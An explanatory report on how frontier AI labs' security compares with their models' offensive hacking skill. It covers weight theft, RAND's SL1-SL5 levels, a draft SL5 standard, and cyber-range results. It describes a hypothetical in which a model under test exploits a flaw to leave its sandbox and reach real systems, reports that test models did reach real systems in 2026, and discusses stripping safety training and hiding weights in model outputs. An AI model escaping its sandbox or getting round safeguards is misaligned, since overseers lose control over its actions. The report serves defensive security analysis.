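# Whether AI labs' infrastructure security keeps pace with their models' offensive cyber skill

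## Why a lab's security has to be judged against its own models

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The skill that lets these models write and repair software also lets them find flaws in other people's software and use those flaws to gain access, which specialists call offensive cyber capability. The labs keep their models on computers that criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services have good reason to break into.

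A company normally plans its security by asking who might attack it, what those attackers can do and what they would gain. At most companies the answers have little to do with the product, but at a frontier lab all three depend partly on its models. The models resemble the tools that attackers will soon have, they are what attackers would most like to steal, and they run on the lab's own network. Security that was adequate for last year's model can therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if the lab has not weakened any of its controls.

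### What a lab has to protect

A lab's most valuable asset is its models' weights, the numbers that hold everything a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the model, provided they also have its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the weights themselves may reveal. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a copied model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

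OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that a lab cannot keep its model weights offline, because users' requests have to reach machines that hold the weights and researchers need them on the clusters where they train new models. An attacker could get in through any of these machines, or through the passwords, keys and digital tokens (together called credentials) that people and programs use to prove who they are. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described training supercomputers built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with separate stores for credentials and a rule that more than one person must approve access to storage containing weights.

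Research code and know-how are a separate asset. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This knowledge is spread across laptops, documents, chat channels and researchers' heads. A researcher can tell an outsider a good idea in conversation, whereas copying model weights takes time and leaves traces because they run to terabytes.

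Labs also maintain test environments, where staff find out what a new model can do, including how well it can hack. Outside evaluators own some of these environments, and other companies own much of the rest of the infrastructure. Anthropic spreads its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. The online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* concludes that a lab's weights are no safer than the companies that host them. Hardware that shields a program's memory from the machine's owner can reduce that dependence, though not reliably against the most capable attackers.

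A lab's security also has to cover its contractors. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For those eleven months, contractors had access to a less protected model than customers did.

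### How a flaw becomes a break-in

All large software contains mistakes. Most are harmless, but some let an outsider make the program reveal data or run commands by sending it a certain kind of input. When the software's makers learn of such a flaw, they issue a correction, called a patch, which everyone who uses the software has to install. Attackers read the patch announcements too, and try to exploit the flaw before users install the patch. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and the defender has to rely on whatever other barriers stand behind the flawed program.

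A single flaw rarely gives an intruder direct access to valuable files. The intruder typically breaks into an unimportant machine, finds credentials there, uses them to reach a better-placed machine, and repeats this until the files are within reach. Then the intruder still has to get the files out. Defenders can stop the attack at any of these steps, which is why security staff put several barriers in a row and monitor activity between them.

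Many break-ins need no software flaw. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, in nine groups, including tricking an employee out of a password, finding a misconfigured system, going through a supplier, and bribing someone. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much, especially what the leading states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, are a serious risk.

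Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Labs often switch safeguards off when they test hacking skill, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. During such a test, the sandbox and whoever is watching it may be the only things keeping the model from reaching outside systems.

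### Outsiders who attack with AI

Suppose a software maker publishes a patch on a Friday evening, and a lab plans to install it on Monday. A criminal group of four people has a model analyze the announcement. By Saturday the model has worked out how to exploit the flaw, and by Sunday it has tried the exploit on every exposed machine belonging to the lab and its suppliers. Five years ago the group would have lacked the staff to do this in a weekend, so installing the patch on Monday would have been soon enough.

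In this case AI changes the attacker's speed and reach, and the lab's own model need not be involved. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes people who abused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company sees the main danger less in mass-produced attack code than in AI help at every stage of a break-in, which lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic found these cases on its own service. It would have no such record of someone running a downloaded model on private hardware, so the cases are weak evidence of how common AI-assisted attacks are.

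A lab's defences should be measured against its own models, even if attackers use others, because attackers may soon have equally capable ones. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. If that lag holds, the model on a lab's servers today is a fair preview of what any attacker can run next year. The lab may see even further ahead than its published models suggest, because it may have stronger ones it hasn't released. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic held an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and did not plan to release it.

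The head start also helps the lab, because its staff can use the new model to find and fix flaws in the lab's own systems before outsiders have anything comparable. The defence is mostly ordinary security done much faster, with fewer machines exposed to the internet, patches installed within hours, logins that require more than a password, and alarms that don't depend on a person reading a log. Whether the head start is long enough depends on how quickly the lab can fix flaws, which often takes longer than finding them.

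### Theft of a skilled model

Suppose an engineer with approved access copies a model's weights and sells them. If the model can barely write a working program, the buyer gets a chatbot and the lab loses money. But if it can break into a well-run company network, the buyer can run many break-ins at once, around the clock, and the victims may be hospitals and power companies that have never dealt with the lab. The engineer got past the same controls in both cases, so the difference in harm comes from the model's skill.

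A more skilled model would do more damage if stolen, even if theft were no more likely. Theft probably is more likely, because a more useful model attracts better-equipped thieves. One reason Anthropic gave for its company-wide security drive in April 2026 was that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The developer's safeguards do not protect the public from a stolen copy. Some safeguards are separate programs that read requests and answers on the lab's servers, and the thief runs the model without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls disabling them trivial for anyone who has the weights. Other safeguards are behaviors the model learned in training, such as refusing to help with an attack. Those travel with the weights, but further training removes them. *A Multi-Tiered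 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments on this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. That model is several generations old, and researchers have since tried to build refusals in more deeply. The *Framework*, citing the International AI Safety Report, describes those methods as promising but hard to make robust. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that a thief can strip the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version that keeps the model's full abilities.

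After a theft, the lab also loses control over how the model is used. Closing a customer's account, adding a filter or withdrawing the model from sale affects only what runs on the lab's own servers. Bengio and colleagues observe that once weights are open to public download, there is no general way to roll back the copies, since a website can delete only those it hosts. If a thief keeps the files private, the lab has no website to ask for their removal. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but thefts may have gone unreported, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

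Two things limit the harm from a theft. The thief needs enough specialised hardware to run a very large model, and the advantage fades as open-weight models catch up. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of that lag implies that a theft would give the thief roughly a year's lead. That is a long time to have a model that can find zero-days in widely used software, and the damage from break-ins during that year would outlast the lead.

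Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, so labs have to prevent the copying. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several measures, including requiring a second employee to approve access to weights, limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and preventing anyone from saving weights outside the protected area. The rate limits rely on the weights' size, since large files take longer to transfer. Know-how takes up much less data, so a lab that guards its weights well may still lose the methods for making the next ones.

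### The lab's own model, acting from inside

In the last case, a model breaches its own lab's systems without a thief or outside attacker being involved. The lab tests a new model by telling it to fetch a file from a practice server, but the server is switched off by mistake. The model looks for another way to complete the task, finds a flaw in a service that connects the sandbox to the rest of the cluster, and takes a file of the same name from a real system. Nobody has told it to attack the lab, and it is only trying to finish the exercise.

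Something close to this is now a practical concern, because in the summer of 2026 models under test at more than one lab reached real systems. Anthropic tells its outside evaluators to confirm that every exercise can be solved, because agents that meet a dead end often look for other routes. It also wants the sandbox sealed and checked before each run, and a monitor that can end the run at once. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the way the test environment was set up.

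A more skilled model makes this case worse because sandboxes are software and have flaws, and a model that is better at finding flaws will find more of them in its own sandbox. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' ability. The company has tightened the isolation of its research workloads so that one compromised part should not give access to the internet or another internal network. It estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

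Traditional security has no good category for such a model. Gekker and colleagues compare it to an insider, because the lab gives it broad access, and to an outside attacker, because it can act at a scale that no employee could. Checks designed for a few thousand staff, such as a colleague's review of unusual requests, do not scale to agents that make requests all day. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market. But the labs' own accounts of 2026 support the paper on this point.

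### What one defence leaves open

A lab can do well against one of these dangers and badly against another. Quick patching does not protect against an engineer who already has permission to open the files. A limit on outgoing data can delay a thief for days, but the commands a model uses to attack an outside system are too small for the limit to stop. Even a perfect sandbox does not stop an outsider who has tricked an employee into giving up a login. Some measures help against more than one danger. Clusters that block all outgoing connections by default, which Anthropic now uses, hinder both thieves and straying models. The dangers can also combine, as when an outsider steers one of the lab's own agents, which is capable and already past the outer defences.

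An overall mark for a lab's security can therefore hide the weakness that matters. A useful judgement has to be specific about the attacker, the asset and the model, and about whether the defences in place would stop the attack. Labs have reason to assess themselves this way. Anthropic has said that its security team concluded in the spring of 2026 that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in response. This is one company's judgement of itself, published without measurements. Other public evidence is needed to establish how wide the gap is between what today's models can attack and what the labs that hold them can defend, and whether it is growing.

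## How a lab's security is graded

The usual scale for a frontier lab's security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop. Labs had begun to promise protection in proportion to their models' abilities, but they had no shared way to describe how much protection a set of measures provides. RAND wanted to give security teams, officials and outside critics a common standard. The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights.

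### How RAND built the scale

RAND listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. A method qualified if the researchers found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts described cases that never became public. The list includes wiretaps, blackmail, armed break-ins, and taking a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server when the main copy is well guarded.

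RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into a single operation. It calls these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
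| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but legitimate access |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people from various professions, one year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
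| OC5 | Leading states on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state agency that already holds a zero-day in widely used software pays little to use it again, so it can do much more with $10 million than a newcomer can. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

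Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed one attempt on an average technology company with only basic protection. Their scores were fairly close for OC1 to OC3 but much further apart for states. Eight methods were rated infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a lab planning only against criminals could overlook them.

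RAND assigned each protective measure to a security level based largely on the scores. If OC3 attackers can use a method and OC2 attackers cannot, the measure against it belongs in SL3. RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts, partly to add backup layers in case some measures fail. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system should stop, and its benchmark lists the measures that experts consider the minimum for doing so.

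### What each level asks for

SL1 should stop amateurs. Its benchmark includes logins that need more than a password, access limited to what each person's job requires, and fairly frequent software updates. Modern cloud services already provide much of this.

Security level 2 (SL2) should stop most opportunistic professional attackers. A lab at this level keeps its model weights on servers, not laptops, pays outsiders who report security flaws, and undergoes mandatory external reviews. RAND does not include insiders among the attackers this level is meant to stop, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only SL2.

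Security level 3 (SL3) adds insiders and criminal syndicates to the attackers a lab should be able to stop. Staff can work with the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team with access to the design and code also tries to break in. RAND tells defenders at this level to assume that the attacker has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the lab, a zero-day vulnerability, or more hours studying the system than its developers have had.

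SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading states. It differs from SL3 mainly in how much the lab may trust its software. OC4 attackers have many zero-days, so RAND's SL4 does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Specialised hardware must limit how fast data can leave the weight store. The lab also needs confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence, up from two at SL3. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself and have the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.

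SL5 goes beyond SL4 towards complete isolation. Except for copies in production use, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection. Hardware and software come from the lab itself or an extremely reliable supplier, and the number of independent security layers rises to eight. Security also takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even if that is the only way to fix a critical fault. RAND still promises less for SL5 than for the lower levels, defining it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that labs would need help from national security agencies.

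RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. For SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

### A first draft of an SL5 standard

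RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a formal compliance standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to write one for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier labs. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, though this does not imply endorsement. Version 0.1 consists of 43 controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue for high-security organisations, with added guidance for AI.

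The draft applies to models that a lab designates as capable enough to need SL5, and to the research, software, inputs and outputs connected with them. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research, where much of a model's value would come from internal work, so the model could be useful without internet access. The draft therefore prohibits all external network connections, which means a public online chatbot could not run on a network that follows the draft.

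Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Enclaves run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. For example, if the weights were two terabytes and the limit were one gigabyte a day, a thief using the entire allowance would need about five and a half years. The paper does not yet set a limit. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimate work must send out.

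The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Every network link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw. The AI chips must be able to block their host computer from reading their memory. Current commercial chips don't meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends partly on the host's processor.

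This first version covers only measures that a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues postpone the many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs, and a detailed mapping to the US Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems. They also list unsolved problems. Private background checks may be too weak without government help, and nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. In the draft, the lab's own security chief accredits its buildings, and the authors ask whether this self-certification provides any meaningful assurance.

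Running models for users at this level of security is a separate problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that organisations could build today with proven technology, but the design's limited connectivity and fixed software make it suitable mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab that sells access to its best model over the internet has no comparable design to adopt.

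### Existing controls, working controls and stopped attackers

When people call a lab's security mature, they may mean that the right controls exist on paper, that the controls work when tested, or that real attackers have tried to get in and failed. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, but its benchmarks are lists of controls. Only expert judgement supports the claim that those controls would stop those attackers, so having every control on the SL3 list does not show that a lab would stop a criminal syndicate.

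A reviewer can check that controls exist by reading policies and inspecting settings, but somebody has to attack the controls to check that they work. The NIST text in the SL5 draft calls for evidence that controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended", and for regular tests of whether data can get out. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the lab similarly tries to steal its own weights.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of one security control in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They considered a thief who has taken over a server that runs a model and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers. In their defence, a separate, trusted server checks whether the model would plausibly have produced each answer. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this slowed the hidden theft more than 200-fold. In their example of a one-terabyte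 model, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The test shows that the control works against this route on models much smaller than those at the frontier, but the control does not stop other kinds of theft, such as physically taking a disk.

It is harder to show that a lab has stopped real attackers. If a lab reports no thefts, its defences may have worked, but it may also be that nobody capable tried or that the lab didn't notice. RAND observes that most long-term intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a lab meets a given security level, especially SL4 or SL5.

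Software can have security certifications and still be compromised, as happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for AI applications. LiteLLM had two common certifications, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Malware got in through another piece of software that LiteLLM depended on, then collected login details across connected systems (Apostol, *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*). A researcher discovered the malware only because a bug in it crashed his computer, and it could otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks (Data Phoenix, *Mercor is the most recent victim of a cyberattack*). Mercor, a training-data company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major breach through LiteLLM (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

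A lab could easily have been in the same position as LiteLLM's users. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes a review of suppliers' security, which a lab could have recorded as complete after asking LiteLLM for its security credentials and filing them. If an engineer then installed the infected version, the attacker would have the engineer's login details, and the review would still be recorded as complete. The levels for research know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed in 2026 include a more practical measure at the third level, which is to fix the exact version of each outside component so that new releases don't enter automatically.

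### What general certificates establish

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation has a system for identifying its information security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months, which is some evidence that they work. The company largely decides which of its systems and services the auditors examine.

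These credentials help rule out labs that lack basic security processes, and they overlap with much of SL1 and SL2. They do not show that a lab could stop a criminal syndicate or an intelligence agency from stealing a particular set of weights. An auditor can confirm that a company approves access requests as its policy requires without anyone having tried to bypass the approval step.

Companies also have a commercial reason to get certified quickly because, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, compliance with these standards can decide whether they win a contract. Delve, the startup that arranged LiteLLM's credentials, promised certification in days instead of weeks or months. An anonymous whistleblower has accused it of inventing evidence of meetings and tests, which Delve denies. If the accusation is true and applies to LiteLLM, some of the certified controls may never have existed;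 otherwise, the malware got in despite genuine certificates.

Standards bodies have begun to write requirements specifically for AI. In *A world first* (2026), the European standards organisation ETSI describes its EN 304 223 as minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. These requirements are closer to a lab's needs than a general office-security certificate, but a lab that expects a leading state to target it has to plan for security well beyond them.

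### Objections to the scale

One objection to the levels is that they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. The attacker's maximum budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so how far behind a lab is when it is "one level short" depends on the level. Counting completed measures doesn't solve this, because RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones matter most. A lab with 90% of the SL3 measures could still lack one it needs to prevent a theft.

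RAND also gives no probability or time limit for a defence that will "likely" work. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) adds both. It says a lab reaches a level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of withstanding the corresponding attacker, who must finish the theft in under two months. This makes the claim more definite and lets readers calculate the effect of repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. But nobody can observe enough state operations against one lab to verify the 95%, so at the higher levels the figure would still be an expert's guess. The levels are more useful for finding missing defences than for calculating the risk of theft.

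Another objection is that the scale focuses on weight theft. A saboteur who corrupts a training run doesn't need to copy the weights, and neither does a model that misuses the lab's computers. RAND acknowledged that protecting models from tampering and disruption is important but left it out of the 2024 report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the framework to research know-how, with separate levels. They note that a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. They also warn that a lab's internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with broad access, could reveal information to staff who lack permission to see it.

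Thiergart and colleagues go further. They also cover tampering and disruption, and they treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. The first draft relies on its defences against spies to cover these threats and has no measures specific to misaligned models. It also lets models write and run research experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, using code that humans have not fully reviewed. A model could spoil the results of those experiments without moving any weights. The objection is still largely correct for sabotage and for models acting from inside.

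The most serious difficulty is that RAND described attackers by their people, time and money before AI models could carry out much of an attack themselves. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. The 2024 report itself warned that some methods could become much more feasible over time.

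The definitions can account for this in two ways. If the classes are fixed at 2024 abilities, OC3 means whatever ten experienced professionals could do in several months that year. An amateur whose model can do the same work now belongs in OC3, and many more attackers reach the higher classes. If the classes instead track what attackers can do today, OC2 means whatever one capable person can now do with $10,000. That class has become stronger, and the SL2 benchmark needs more measures. Either way, a lab that met the SL2 benchmark in 2024 and has added nothing since may no longer stop a lone professional with $10,000.

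But AI does not strengthen every method of attack equally. A good model can help an amateur find software flaws, but it doesn't provide a state's legal cover, a state's access to communications networks or an agent inside the lab. An amateur might match a state agency at finding flaws but remain far behind a criminal gang at bribing staff. On RAND's single scale, each class of attacker is assumed to be able to do everything the class below can, so such an amateur fits none of the classes. A lab facing one would need some SL4 defences against software attacks well before it needed SL4 building security and staff vetting.

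## How a model's offensive cyber skill is measured

RAND's classes describe attackers by their people, time and money, which a model doesn't have, so testers measure a model's skill by giving it a target and seeing whether it breaks in. Labs run these tests themselves and also give outside testers access to their models. Much of the public evidence comes from Irregular, a security-testing company, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government.

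Testers run the model as an agent that works alone over many steps. They give it a computer with security tools, a goal and a budget of tokens. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up the budget. AISI has allowed access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it. Testers usually switch the safeguards off, so the score describes the model that a thief would have or that researchers run inside the lab, rather than the filtered product that customers use.

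### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A capture-the-flag puzzle is a small, self-contained system with a weakness built in. The tester hides a string of letters and numbers, called a "flag", in the system, and the model succeeds if it submits that string. This makes scoring quick and automatic, so testers can run many puzzles several times each.

AISI's suite has 95 puzzles at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The advanced ones cover skills such as breaking flawed encryption and working out what disguised malware does. AISI describes apprentice-level tasks as work for someone with less than a year's experience, while expert-level tasks typically need ten years or more.

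No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4% in a comparison reported by The Decoder, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the slightly older GPT-5.4. The gap between the top two was within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two reports, so a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

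These scores don't measure most of what makes a break-in hard. The model knows that the puzzle has a solution, while a real intruder doesn't know whether there is a way in. The model also needs only one skill at a time and rarely has to carry what it learns on one machine over to the next. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gave two reasons for AISI to build larger simulations: puzzles have limited complexity, and they represent defensive monitoring poorly.

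### Flaws in real software

A more realistic test replaces the invented target with a product that people use. ExploitBench, for example, consists of 20 serious flaws, spread over 13 releases, in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model succeeds if it can use a flaw to run its own commands, according to the security vendor MindFort. The flaws are already known, so the benchmark measures whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack more than whether it can find one.

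OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. An online commentary, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder. The model may also have seen public discussion of the older ones in training, in which case part of the 100% reflects memory. Either way, only the rebuilt version leaves room for a stronger model to score higher.

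Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark also tests discovery. The model receives current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security objective that the testers can verify. Nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to the objective. Some challenges require the model to find a zero-day, and others require it to exploit a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges, which Irregular grouped by expected difficulty.

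| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had cost the same per token, Astra's successful runs would also have been substantially cheaper. Both models did better on the Hard tier than on the Medium tier, so Irregular's predictions are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The predictions did hold for the Elite tier, where neither model solved anything.

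During these tests GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, let the model run its own commands on the server. Another, in a common browser, worked only because the testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. A third let a phone app change text messages that it had permission only to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products. These findings are stronger evidence of skill than a puzzle score, because nobody knew beforehand that the flaws existed.

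Failures are also hard to interpret because no flaws have been planted. A puzzle always contains a flaw to find, but the product in a FrontierCyber challenge may have none that would meet the objective, so a model can fail without having missed anything. A score of 100% may be impossible, and it isn't clear from a zero on the Elite tier whether the model was close. The benchmark also tests products one at a time, whereas an intruder who has broken into a database still has to reach whatever the owner is protecting.

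Irregular tests longer operations separately with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage scenarios in which the model must plan an attack, adapt, and recover when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to reach a target. AISI built its range The Last Ones to resemble a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all. Testers record both the number of runs that reach the end and the average number of steps completed, so a run that fails at step 25 still provides information.

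In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 (AISI). GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts each are too few to tell whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 is better. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5.

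The result also depends on which version of a model AISI tests. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before. The same update reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Labs keep training a model under the same name, so a test run a month before release may understate the skill of the version the lab eventually has.

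A low success rate can still be enough for a patient attacker. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which is true in The Last Ones because nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the other four much harder.

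AISI also designed The Last Ones to be solvable, with weaknesses to find at each stage. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but drew no such conclusion about well-defended networks.

### Zero Energy

To test that harder case, AISI built Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to learn whether a model can find a way through a well-designed network when nobody has intentionally planted one.

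*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate domains for office work, system management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no network login details. To succeed, it must gain administrative control of the research domain and prove it by recovering a secret belonging to the main administrator's account. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

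Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

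This is much firmer evidence than 3 successes in 10. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete all 12 runs only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher than that. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is slightly weaker because its record leaves out unfinished runs. If the model was struggling in those runs, its perfect score overstates its success rate.

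Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour suggests that the models did more than apply known methods in the right order, which would have been enough for many steps in an easier range. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that threshold partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

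Several conditions made the task easier than breaking into a real company with the same defences. Most importantly, a misconfigured router in the range gave the models access to protected internal services that they should have reached only after breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs are therefore better evidence of what the models could do with that access than of whether they could have gained it themselves. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent patches.

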